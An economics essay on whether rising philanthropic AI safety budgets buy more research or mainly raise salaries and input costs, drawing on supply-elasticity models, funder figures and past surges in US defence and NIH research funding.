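# Salary inflation and rising input costs under growing AI safety budgets

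## AI safety budgets and what they are spent on

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, such as systems that escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. Philanthropic grants fund much of the field and have grown several-fold since 2024. Safety organisations spend them mainly on three inputs, which are staff time, office space and compute (the processing power needed to run or train AI models). If the supply of these inputs grows more slowly than the money, part of the money goes into higher prices for them.

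Suppose a charity receives $2 million a year and employs ten researchers at a total cost of $200,000 each. If its funder doubles the grant, the charity could employ twenty researchers at the same cost each, or keep its ten and pay them twice as much. More likely it would do some of both and employ, say, sixteen researchers at $250,000 each. The grant would then have grown by 100% and the staff by 60%.

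In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving reported a grant of $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the progress of AI. The grant is more than double Coefficient's support for Epoch over the previous four years. Yearly funding therefore rises from less than $8.5 million to about $22.7 million, an increase by a factor of at least about 2.7. Epoch is "roughly tripling its capacity". Taken at face value, the two figures suggest that most of the money will buy more work. But the tripling is a plan, and "capacity" could mean staff, computing power or output. Coefficient also intends some of the new money to raise pay, since the same post encourages grantees to consider bigger compute budgets and "higher salaries to compete for top talent".

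### Employers and funders

Safety researchers work for four kinds of employer. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They fund their safety teams with company money, which counts of philanthropic giving leave out. Some governments have their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Universities also host safety research, partly funded by grants from foundations such as Schmidt Sciences. The fourth kind is safety nonprofits, which are independent of the labs and work mainly on reducing risks from advanced AI. They include Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even when they may be untrustworthy, and METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own. All four want to hire many of the same people. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving’s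 CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that government institutes have struggled to retain staff.

The nonprofits depend on a small number of donors. Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor, supplies much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises other wealthy donors. Some recipients rely on a single funder. Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), said in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that Coefficient would be its only funder at the start.

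Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, publishes the fullest recent list of funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which it last updated on 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
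| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Four smaller funders together | about $7m | about $33m |
| Sum | about $570m | about $1,850m |

The totals are not fully reliable, particularly the one for 2026. Some money is counted twice because a few funders on the list give through others. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that covers all its causes, including animal welfare. Longview has taken down the page listing its $200 million target. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its safety-related grants by the start of November, so its entry is Manifund's estimate. Without that entry, the 2026 total falls to $1.6 billion, still nearly three times the 2025 figure.

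Coefficient's own numbers give a steadier view of the trend because they come from one funder using one definition. It committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and building up the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it was on track to pass $1 billion for the year. August 2026 alone accounted for $352 million, about as much as the whole of 2025. (Manifund's higher figure for 2025 comes from adding up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, which have a different scope.)

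*Grantmaking for AI safety*, by 80,000 Hours, put all donations to the field in 2017 at around $9 million. Its best guess was that philanthropists had given under $5 billion to AI safety in total as of mid-2026. 80,000 Hours is a careers charity whose main funder is Coefficient, so it is not a detached observer, but a separate count is compatible with its guess. When *Announcing Trace* introduced Manifund's grant database, the database held $2.8 billion of grants going back to 2003, though that total includes estimates as well as published grants, and some grants for other causes. By either count, 2026 alone will make up a large part of the field's lifetime funding.

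Committed money is spent later, though. Redwood's latest grant runs for two years and Epoch's runs for three, as does the $28.7 million that Coefficient recommended in September 2025 for FAR.AI, another safety research nonprofit (Longterm Wiki, 2026). A billion dollars committed in 2026 therefore pays for much less than a billion dollars of salaries and computing that year. Prices may still rise early, because a charity with three years of funding in hand can make better job offers immediately. How quickly funders can commit money depends partly on the number of grantmakers, which Hazell (2026) puts at perhaps 30 to 60 worldwide in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*.

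### Money from lab shares

Funders expect much more money to come from people who own shares in the frontier labs. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their holdings. Many of its employees have also pledged shares, and the company matches each pledged share with up to three of its own. There is reason to think safety groups will receive some of this. The Transformer article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* traces the close ties between Anthropic's staff and effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most cost-effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI risk as a main cause. It also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, as writing that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review its safety claims.

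Anthropic is now publicly listed, so these shares can be turned into spendable money. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026 and that trading began the next day. The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. At the 23 November closing price of $87.64, the company's new Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the shares, was worth about $74 billion. Together, the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match came to about $144 billion. The founders' pledges would add $112 billion at the listing price.

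Very little of this money can reach charities yet. According to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Most of the rest is under a lock-up, a contractual ban on selling that lasts up to 180 days and could run until mid-May 2027. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that many employees also cannot give away the bulk of their shares before spring. The founders' lock-up can last a year. Even after that, donors may leave the money in donor-advised funds, which hold a gift until the donor chooses a charity and have no yearly payout requirement. Anthropic has set no timetable for payments from its Public Benefit Fund, and its filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable.

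OpenAI is further from going public. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reported in September that Altman, the company's chief executive, had ruled out a listing that year. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and had cut the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion after investors were less interested than it had hoped.

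The most widely circulated estimate of new giving is about $40 billion a year. Berger gave Smith this figure, based on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the two listings would create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets. If donors spend a tenth of that each year, they will give a little under $40 billion. The estimate covers every cause, including malaria nets, animal welfare, universities and food banks, and nobody knows what fraction will go to AI safety. A twentieth would be $2 billion a year, slightly more than Manifund expects all funders to give the field in 2026, so even a small fraction could double the field's income.

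Some safety groups will refuse some of the new money. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and that in practice its rules have been stricter. If others follow, the new money will be concentrated in the organisations that accept it.

### Reading a nonprofit's accounts

A pay rise erodes a budget more when pay makes up a larger share of it. For American charities, the natural source for that share is Form 990, the public tax return in which they report their spending and the pay of their highest-paid staff. The form divides staff costs into officers' pay, other wages, benefits and payroll tax, and lists premises under "occupancy". It has no standard line for compute, so a charity may enter the rent of computer chips under information technology or among its other expenses, where readers can identify it only if the charity labels it.

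The form also states the number of employees, and dividing total spending by that number gives a cost per employee. The count includes everyone who drew a wage during the calendar year, even for a single summer, but leaves out contractors. The resulting figure is therefore too low for charities that hire many short-term staff and too high for those that rely on contractors.

Total spending can be a very misleading measure of research, as Redwood's accounts show. Its expenses fell from $12.8 million in 2022, according to the company-data site Intellispect, to $2.92 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. In 2022 Redwood also ran Constellation, a shared office that housed other organisations, so the drop doesn't necessarily reflect a collapse in research, and dividing the 2022 total by the number of Redwood's own researchers would greatly overstate the cost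 of each one. Income is an even worse guide, because grants arrive irregularly and in large sums. Redwood took in just $22,100 in 2024 and drew on its reserves to cover its expenses.

Coefficient has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. That is at least $35 million a year, or twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024. Hiring alone probably could not absorb that increase, so compute presumably accounts for a substantial part of it.

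*MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, on the charity-data site Impala, lists a yearly budget of about $8.2 million for METR and dates it to 2025. The figure may describe an earlier year, because the newest METR tax return on record in May 2026 covered the 2024 fiscal year, according to GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* (2026). This delay matters because the surge came in 2026, and a charity whose accounts follow the calendar year has until May 2027 to file for that year, or until November 2027 with an extension.

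### Nominal and real spending

Nominal spending is the number of dollars an organisation spends. Real spending adjusts that number for the rise in input prices, so it measures how much the organisation is buying. The adjustment weights each input's price change by that input's share of the original budget.

Suppose a charity spends 70% of its budget on staff, 20% on compute and 10% on premises. (These shares are invented for illustration.) If the pay of comparable staff rises by 20%, the price of compute falls by 10% and rents rise by 5%, the charity's input prices rise by 14 − 2 + 0.5 = 12.5%. If its budget doubles over the same period, its real spending grows by about 78%, since 2 ÷ 1.125 is about 1.78. Under the same conditions, a charity that spends 40% on staff, 50% on compute and 10% on premises would see its input prices rise by only 3.5% and its real spending grow by about 93%. The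 same pay rise therefore takes up more of a new grant at an organisation that spends a larger share of its budget on staff.

A salary bill can rise without salary inflation. In the charity with ten researchers, the bill doubled from $2 million to $4 million, mostly because headcount rose by 60%. Cost per person rose by 25%, which could also have several causes. If wages across the economy rose by 8% over the same period, and the six new hires' greater experience raised the average by another 10%, a rise of about 5% would remain unexplained.

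If senior researchers do correspondingly more or better work, the funder got something for the 10% spent on experience, and real spending on staff rose by 76%, more than headcount alone suggests. The 8% reduced what the grant could buy, but it would have done so even if AI safety funding had not grown. Only the last 5% could be an effect of safety funding on safety researchers' salaries, and it could also have come from frontier labs raising their own offers.

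## How extra money divides between higher prices and more work

How much work a larger grant buys depends mainly on how many more people will do the work when pay rises. Economists measure this with the supply elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by 1%. If a 10% pay rise brings in 5% more researchers, the elasticity is 0.5.

Spending on researchers equals their number times their average pay, so spending can double without anyone new joining. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, started with the extreme case, assuming that the number of US scientists in research does not respond to pay at all. A research subsidy then goes entirely into wages, because firms can hire more scientists only by taking them from one another. The assumption is too strong for any real market,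 but Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that a significant part of US federal research money did go into pay.

A small model covers the cases in between. Let L be the number of researchers willing to work at yearly pay w, and suppose that

L = A · w^e

where e is the supply elasticity and A stands for how many people have the skills and the interest. Suppose also that employers spend their whole budget B on staff and pay everyone the same, so that B = w · L. Substituting the first equation into the second gives B = A · w^(1+e). Pay then grows in proportion to B^(1/(1+e)), and staff numbers grow in proportion to B^(e/(1+e)). Doubling the budget has these effects:

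| Supply elasticity | Rise in pay | Rise in staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% |
| 5 | 12% | 78% |
| 10 | 7% | 88% |

The charity that doubled its budget went from ten researchers to sixteen and raised pay by 25%, which fits a supply elasticity of about 2.1. An employer can refuse to raise pay, but then it must leave posts empty or accept weaker candidates. If it accepts weaker candidates, the price of research still rises, but the increase doesn't appear in salary figures.

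### Hiring from a larger pool

Safety nonprofits can hire people from frontier labs, universities and government institutes, as well as people new to the field. They therefore face the residual supply of researchers, which is the supply left for one group of employers after all the others have hired. Residual supply can be far more elastic than the total supply.

To see why, let S be the number of researchers in the whole pool, D the number who work for other employers and N the number at nonprofits, so that N = S − D. When pay across the market rises by 1%, S grows by e%. Other employers cut back by |d|%, where d is the elasticity of their demand (a negative number, since employers want fewer people when pay is higher). Nonprofits can hire both the newcomers and the people whom others let go. Dividing by N turns this into a percentage of nonprofit staff:

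elasticity facing nonprofits = e · (S / N) + |d| · (D / N)

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 researchers, 1,000 of them at nonprofits, with e = 0.5 and d = −0.5, the elasticity of researcher supply to nonprofits is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5. If all nonprofit budgets double, pay rises by only about 7%.

That figure assumes a constant elasticity of 9.5, but the elasticity falls as nonprofits take up more of the market. Solving the supply and demand equations with a changing elasticity gives a pay rise of about 9% and 832 extra nonprofit staff, of whom 447 are new to the pool and 385 come from other employers. A safety donor would count the move of those 385 people as a gain if they had been making AI models more capable, but it would add no safety work if they had been doing equally good safety work at a university.

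Romer discussed the same issue for government grants, which can raise employment at the firms that receive them while reducing it elsewhere. That is worthwhile only if the grantmaker chooses better projects than the market would, and he thought even strong supporters of the grants hesitated to claim that it does. Safety donors don't hesitate, since they give because they believe the market puts too few researchers on safety. Similarly, most evidence shows that new government jobs attract people who would otherwise have worked in the private sector, according to *effects of public sector employment on economy*, a review from IZA World of Labor.

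Hiring by the labs can raise pay as much as donors' money does. In the same invented pool, if nonprofit budgets stay fixed and the other employers want 10% more researchers at any given rate of pay, pay rises by about 9%, the same as when nonprofit budgets doubled. The nonprofits can then afford only 921 of their 1,000 staff. A pay rise at nonprofits during a funding surge is therefore weak evidence that the surge caused it.

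All of this assumes that every one of the 10,000 researchers would take a nonprofit job at the going rate. Perhaps only 1,500 people care enough about safety to do so, with 1,000 at nonprofits and 500 on safety teams elsewhere. The answer then changes completely, even though e and d are the same:

| Pool of possible staff | Elasticity facing nonprofits | Rise in pay when budgets double | Rise in nonprofit staff |
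|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AI researchers | 9.5 | 9% | 83% |
| 1,500 people committed to safety | 1.0 | 44% | 39% |
| 1,000 people, all already at nonprofits | 0.5 | 59% | 26% |

The number of available candidates depends on the post. A nonprofit that needs a software engineer can probably recruit from the whole technology industry, while one that needs somebody to lead a new line of alignment research may have only a few dozen candidates. If so, a surge in funding should raise pay much more for senior researchers than for engineers or operations staff, and the average increase across all staff would understate the increase for senior researchers.

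Estimates from other labour markets are closer to the small pool than to the large one. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, collected 73 studies of the elasticity facing a single employer, which is the percentage by which its workforce grows when it alone raises pay by 1%. The median was 1.9 and the mean 3.0, and nine in ten were no higher than about 6.3. The usual explanation for such low figures is something my formula leaves out: workers also care about things other than pay, and they disagree about which jobs are better.

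The estimate of 9.5 treats all jobs at the same pay as interchangeable, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess. Nonprofits as a group should also face a lower elasticity than any single nonprofit, because people who move from one nonprofit to another don't add to the total number of staff. At an elasticity of 1.9, doubling the budget raises pay by 27% and staff by 57%. The studies cover nurses, shop workers, Uber drivers and many others, but not AI safety researchers.

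Rival employers may also match a raise to avoid losing staff. In the pool of 10,000, if other employers refused to give up any staff, d would be zero and the elasticity facing nonprofits would fall from 9.5 to 5. Caldwell and colleagues describe mixed evidence on matching. When a US law raised nurses' pay at veterans' hospitals, Staiger and colleagues (2010) found that other hospitals in the area raised theirs too, and that the effect faded with distance. Derenoncourt and Weil (2025) found no such response when large retailers set their own minimum wages.

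### The cost of raising everyone's pay

Suppose a nonprofit pays each of its 50 staff $250,000 and must offer $300,000 to attract ten more. If it pays everyone the new rate, its salary bill rises from $12.5 million to $18 million. Of that increase, $3 million pays the new staff and $2.5 million goes to raises for existing staff, so each added person costs the nonprofit $550,000.

In general, one more researcher costs w · (1 + 1/e), where w is the salary and e is the elasticity. This covers the new person's pay and the raises needed to attract them. The cost is 11% above the salary at an elasticity of 9.5, double the salary at 1 (roughly the case in the example), and triple at 0.5.

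The nonprofit could avoid the $2.5 million by paying only the newcomers more. Noll (2004) explains in *“Buyer Power” and Economic Policy* that a large buyer who negotiates separately with each seller can buy the same quantity without paying them all the highest price. Paying people different amounts is harder in an office of 50 who do similar work and may know each other's salaries. Signing bonuses or a more senior grade for new posts would keep some of the saving but might cause resentment.

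A small charity that can fill its posts without moving the market rate is a price-taker, so an extra researcher costs it one salary. But many small charities hiring at once can raise the rate, and a funder that supports most of them pays for the raises at each charity it supports. If the elasticity of labor supply to the whole group were 1.9, an extra researcher on $250,000 would cost such a funder about $380,000. A grantmaker who looks at one budget at a time will miss the additional cost.

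The funder could respond by discouraging grantees from raising pay, but Noll's analysis shows that a buyer that holds back to keep prices low buys too little. Here, that would mean turning away researchers whose work is worth more than the pay they ask for. Charities that agreed to cap salaries could also face legal trouble, since Noll treats collusion among buyers as no different from collusion among sellers under antitrust law.

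### Adding compute and space

In another invented example, a charity again spends 70% of its budget on staff, 20% on compute and 10% on space, but compute becomes more expensive instead of cheaper. The three prices rise by 20%, 35% and 10% respectively. Weighted by those shares, the charity's costs rise by 14 + 7 + 1 = 22%. If its budget doubles, it can buy 2 ÷ 1.22 = 1.64 times as much, an increase of 64%.

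Fixed weights slightly overstate the loss, because the charity can buy less of the inputs whose prices have risen most. In this example, the index would rise by 21.8% instead of 22% if the charity kept the share of its spending on each input constant.

Safety funding caused at most part of the 22% rise in costs. Safety organisations probably buy too little compute to affect its price, so chips would have become more expensive with or without their grants. If pay had stayed flat while compute and space became more expensive, costs would have risen by 8% and the doubled budget would have bought 85% more. The new grants' effect on salaries therefore explains at most the gap between 85% and 64%.

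US medical research has an official index of this kind, the Biomedical Research and Development Price Index. According to NIH's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP) Price Index* page, the yearly change in the index shows how much the budget of the National Institutes of Health must change to keep its purchasing power. Sekar and Angert (2026), writing for the Congressional Research Service, noted that the agency's funding rose by between 3% and 9% in every year from 2016 to 2023. Adjusted for these price changes, they still estimated its 2026 funding at 10.3% below the 2003 peak.

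A charity that cannot find researchers can spend more on compute instead. Romer considered the argument that research subsidies can likewise pay for more equipment, but replied that equipment made up only 5% to 7% of university research spending, so a government that wanted more of it could subsidise it directly for far less. His objection is weaker where compute is a large part of the budget, but extra compute helps only if someone has worthwhile experiments to run on it.

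### Short-run and long-run supply

Supply is less elastic in the first year of a surge than in the fifth. Most people consider a new job only occasionally, and some people who would make good safety researchers need training or a visa first. Caldwell and colleagues cite work by Bassier and Manning (2025), who found an elasticity of 1 to 2 in the short run and 4 to 6 in the long run in the setting they studied. At the midpoints of these ranges, a doubled budget would raise pay by 32% at first but only 12% once supply had caught up. Employers rarely cut salaries, so the difference would more likely disappear through several years of small raises.

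Formal education responds more slowly still. A doctorate takes four to eight years, and Romer suspected that students often choose one without knowing what they would earn with it. His assistant asked 60 leading US graduate programmes in science and engineering for information on their graduates' salaries, and none supplied any, whereas seven of ten business schools included it in the first packet they sent.

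Foreign students responded more than citizens. Between 1986 and 1995, yearly US doctorates in natural science and engineering rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 among citizens and doubled from 4,500 to 9,000 among non-citizens. Universities had added places during those years, so the figures don't isolate the effect of pay. But they fit Van Reenen's view in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy* (2022) that the supply of researchers is hard to expand quickly but not fixed, especially when a country admits immigrants.

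AI safety may adjust faster than this, because an experienced machine-learning engineer can change topic without taking another degree. Funders can also pay for training directly, which raises A in the model instead of B. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the salary budget increases staff by 26%. A 41% increase in the number of people willing to work at any given pay would add as many staff without increasing the salary budget, and pay per person would fall. Van Reenen favours funding training for research in general, provided that the new people are not much less productive and do not drift into other work. The second condition is a serious concern for safety funders, since frontier labs want people with the same training.

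### Raises as transfers

Higher pay transfers money from employers to workers. In economics, a rent is pay above the minimum that would have persuaded someone to do the job. As Noll points out, rents are by definition not needed to get people to do the work, so how employer and worker divide them only affects who gets the money. Society loses something only when a person gives up other useful work to take the job.

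When the nonprofit grew from 50 staff to 60, the $2.5 million in raises went to people who were already working there for $250,000. The ten new hires would have come for between $250,000 and $300,000. If the average was $275,000 and reflects the value of what they gave up, the real cost of the expansion is $2.75 million. The other $2.75 million of the added spending is a transfer from donors to researchers.

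A donor may still regret the transfer, because the same money could have paid for other projects. The loss to the donor's cause depends on what the researchers do with the money. Suppose each of the 50 existing staff pays 35% tax on the $50,000 raise and gives half of the remainder to charities that the donor also values. Before any tax relief on the gifts, those charities receive about $810,000, which reduces the net cost per added person from $550,000 to roughly $470,000. Staff who intend to give the money back to their own employer would do better to decline the raise, because they would avoid the tax.

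Whether someone "would have worked anyway" also depends on whether we consider one charity's budget or the whole field's. If the market rate has risen to $300,000, a charity that still pays $250,000 may lose staff to another safety group, so the raise is a necessary expense for it. For the field as a whole, the raise is a transfer to staff, because they would have done safety work at the old rate if safety groups hadn't outbid each other.

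Some apparent rents encourage investment over a longer period. Noll distinguishes pure rents from income that repays an investment already made. A manufacturer will keep selling a finished product at a price that never recovers its development cost, but it won't develop the next one. Similarly, a researcher who has finished a doctorate might accept $150,000, while a student deciding whether to start one looks at what researchers earn. The part of a raise that changes nobody's behaviour this year may therefore bring in recruits several years from now.

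### What the model needs as inputs

To apply the model, a funder would need the price of the same work at two dates, and average salaries are a poor substitute. The charity that went from ten researchers to sixteen had an apparent elasticity of 2.1, based on a 25% rise in cost per person. After adjusting for general wage growth and the new hires' greater experience, the rise is about 5%. If the added experience is counted as extra work, the elasticity is about 11, so the same accounts support opposite conclusions about whether money can buy more research.

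Even clean data on pay and headcount can be used to estimate the supply elasticity only if something other than supply caused the change. Caldwell and colleagues regard randomly varied pay offers as the best evidence, but few employers will agree to this. Surveys that ask people to choose between hypothetical jobs are easier to run, and Mas and Pallais (2017) found that such surveys gave results consistent with those of field experiments. A survey of machine-learning researchers could vary salary, employer and topic to estimate how many people outside the safety field would consider joining it.

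Studies that use a sudden increase in demand for a firm's products give an average elasticity of 4.1, about twice the average from studies of outside changes to wages, possibly because growing firms also recruit harder or improve working conditions. A charity with a new grant can do the same, so the higher figure may be the better guide to how many people it can hire, though not to how workers respond to pay alone.

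Funders would also need to know where new hires came from, what they had been working on, and whether their old employers replaced them. Job applications usually include the first two, but only the former employer can say whether it filled the position, and labs have little reason to publish that.

Comparing charities that received grants with charities that did not can miss the effect of funding on wages. Van Reenen explains that when funding raises wages across a market, funded and unfunded employers both pay more, so comparing them does not reveal the increase. A better comparison group would be researchers with similar skills in a field that AI employers do not recruit from, if such a field still exists.

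## What earlier research funding surges did to scientists' pay

The US government has raised its research spending sharply several times since the 1950s, and economists have used these surges to estimate how much of the money went into scientists' pay. The share was about half for some occupations in the 1980s, but probably much less for biomedical research around 2000, perhaps because laboratories could recruit worldwide.

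### Defence research in the 1980s

The best-known estimate is Goolsbee's, from 1998. Most spending on research and development (R&D) goes on salaries, so he used a regression to estimate how much more scientists and engineers earn when federal R&D spending is higher. He took their wages from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of American households. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) gives the period as 1968 to 1994.

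During the defence build-up between 1980 and 1984, federal R&D spending rose by 11% as a fraction of GDP. According to Romer, Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' wages by 5%. If spending on these two occupations grew in line with the total, about half of the extra money went to higher wages and the rest to more work. Romer was surprised that such crude data showed so strong an effect.

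The pattern across occupations supports Goolsbee's interpretation. Wages also rose for electrical, mechanical and metallurgical engineers, who did a lot of defence work, but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little. A general boom in technical pay would have raised wages in both groups.

The comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes in defence industries, though. The federal R&D total is a single figure each year, so 27 years of data contain only 27 values of it, however many scientists the survey covers. The Pentagon was also buying more aircraft and missiles in the early 1980s, which would have raised aeronautical engineers' pay even with a flat research budget. Some of the 5% may therefore reflect weapons production rather than research funding.

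Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30% to 50% too high, because they count higher wages as additional research. An estimated 10% increase in research would then be a true increase of between 6.7% and 7.7%. He also argued that federal money reduces private research directly. A computer manufacturer with no federal contracts still has to match the pay that defence contractors offer electrical engineers, so it can afford fewer of them.

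### What comparisons between firms miss

Many later studies are more favourable to research subsidies. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviews about twenty years of these studies and concludes that both grants and tax credits lead firms to spend more of their own money on R&D. But R&D spending includes pay, so higher salaries can raise it without any increase in research, and comparisons between firms can hide this.

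Suppose two firms each employ ten researchers at $100,000, and one of them wins a grant. It hires two more people, and the extra demand pushes the market wage up to $105,000. The other firm's budget hasn't changed, so it can now afford only 9.5 researchers. Both firms pay $105,000, so comparing them suggests that the grant had no effect on wages. The comparison also overstates the gain in research, because the funded firm has 2.5 more researchers than the unfunded one, while total employment has risen by only 1.5.

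Studies that cover many firms and years have the same problem, but it is harder to see. They usually include time dummies, a separate term for each year that absorbs whatever happened to all firms in that year. Researchers add them to remove the effects of inflation and recessions, but as Van Reenen points out, they also remove a market-wide rise in scientists' wages. Goolsbee could detect the rise because he compared years and occupations instead of funded and unfunded firms, but anything else that changed in those years can distort his result.

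### Training scientists instead of subsidising jobs

Romer concluded from Goolsbee's result that grants and tax credits do not produce more research workers, whereas paying universities to train more scientists would increase their number and lower their wage. He calculated that raising US research spending by 1% of GDP, then about $100 billion a year, would require roughly 500,000 more research workers at $200,000 each for pay and equipment.

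Higher wages should eventually attract students even without training subsidies. Romer argued that this had not happened because American universities discouraged students from studying science and engineering. A university with a fixed number of history and English professors has little reason to let students move into physics. Science departments can keep their teaching loads down by marking strictly, while other departments attract students with generous grades. In a sample of 21 selective universities, 54% of students in second-level mathematics courses received an A or a B, compared with 85% in English. Among white students, 9% entered university planning to major in engineering and 5% graduated in it.

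He therefore proposed training grants that would reward universities for raising the share of undergraduates who take science degrees, along with better-funded fellowships for graduate students. The number of engineering graduates was no higher in 1995 than in 1981, which supported his case.

Petroleum engineering is a strong counterexample. Oil companies had hired few new engineers for decades, but in the early 2000s they needed many more and raised starting pay. Freeman and Salzman's *Engineering in a Global Economy* summarises a study by Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn, which found that the number of graduates began to rise within two to three years and by 2012 was five times the 2005–06 figure. Two of the largest departments, both in Texas, limited their growth because they feared a later collapse in jobs, but other universities took the students instead.

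The two cases may be compatible, because a small specialty can have an elastic supply of workers even when the larger profession around it does not. Petroleum engineering is a small field, so it could multiply its intake by attracting a small fraction of the students from other branches of engineering. Engineering as a whole would have to draw students from other subjects.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

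The surge most like the current growth in AI safety funding, at least in speed, began in 1998. Over five years, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2025) records annual increases of 14% to 17%, followed by much slower growth. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examined how the doubling affected scientists.

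The biomedical research price index, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles for NIH, covers pay as well as equipment, supplies and other costs. Freeman and Van Reenen report that the NIH budget grew by 76% when adjusted for consumer prices but by only 66% when adjusted with the biomedical index. The price of research inputs therefore rose about 6% more than consumer prices over the five years.

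The doubling probably did not cause all of that 6%, because research prices usually rise a little faster than consumer prices. The years after the doubling give a rough comparison. Between 2003 and 2025 the NIH budget grew by 73%, to $47.0 billion, but its purchasing power fell by 8.8%, which implies that research prices rose by about 90%, or 3.0% a year. During the doubling they rose by about 20%, or 3.7% a year. Consumer prices rose by roughly 2.5% a year in both periods, so the doubling may have raised research prices by about 4% in total.

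That is a small price effect for a real budget increase of 66%. The average could hide larger raises for the scientists in greatest demand. On the other hand, the late 1990s were good years for pay across the American economy, so 4% would overstate the budget's effect. Even so, the index is hard to reconcile with a repeat of the 1980s, when a far smaller funding increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2%.

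Immigration is a likely reason. Freeman and Van Reenen found that the number of postdocs, researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorates, grew rapidly during the doubling. Much of the growth came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also trained outside the United States. Defence employers often have to hire American citizens, so they could not meet a surge in demand by hiring foreign researchers.

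The doubling also changed the size of grants. The table shows new applications for the R01, the standard NIH grant to a scientist who runs a laboratory.

| Year | Applications | Grants awarded | Success rate | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | $217,348 |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | $345,426 |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | $359,911 |
| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | $382,782 |

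Between 1997 and 2003 the number of new grants rose by 30% and their average value by 59%, so more of the extra money went into larger grants than into additional ones. At the rate of price growth during the doubling, research inputs would have become about 24% more expensive over those six years, which means the average grant could buy roughly 28% more in 2003 than in 1997. Applications rose almost as fast as awards, which left an applicant's chances nearly unchanged.

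The number of researchers grew much less than real spending. Postdocs in the biological sciences increased by 18% during the doubling, and full-time senior faculty in the life sciences by 13%. The rest of the money must have paid for other things, such as equipment, or for more of existing scientists' time. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) models researchers who reallocate their working hours when their funding grows, and leaving out this response makes a budget increase look only about half as productive. So even if the number of scientists is fixed, as Romer assumes, the amount of research can grow if they do less teaching or administration.

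It is less clear whether the doubling produced much more science. Freeman and Van Reenen cite figures showing that American laboratories' biomedical publications grew steadily after 1999, with no obvious acceleration. They also cite Jacob and Lefgren's comparison of scientists who narrowly won or missed an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000, which found that winning made only a small difference to later publications. Some of those who missed out presumably found money elsewhere, so this result is weak evidence about the value of the whole budget.

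A later surge gives some evidence on project quality. In 2009 the economic stimulus law gave NIH more than $10 billion on top of its regular budget, an increase of about a third. Clancy's *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D* describes a study by Park, Lee and Kim, which found that projects funded with this money had publication results between 7% and 43% worse than ordinary NIH projects, depending on the measure. A price index would not show this drop in quality, because it tracks only what researchers cost.

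### Young researchers and the stall

Freeman and Van Reenen argue that a surge should raise pay and job opportunities more for new graduates than for established scientists. But new graduates are also the most at risk when growth stops. The number of laboratory heads barely changed during the doubling, so the new postdocs were competing for about as many independent positions as before. About three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs in the 1970s, but by the 2000s no more than 20% to 30% of a much larger group could expect to do research at a university.

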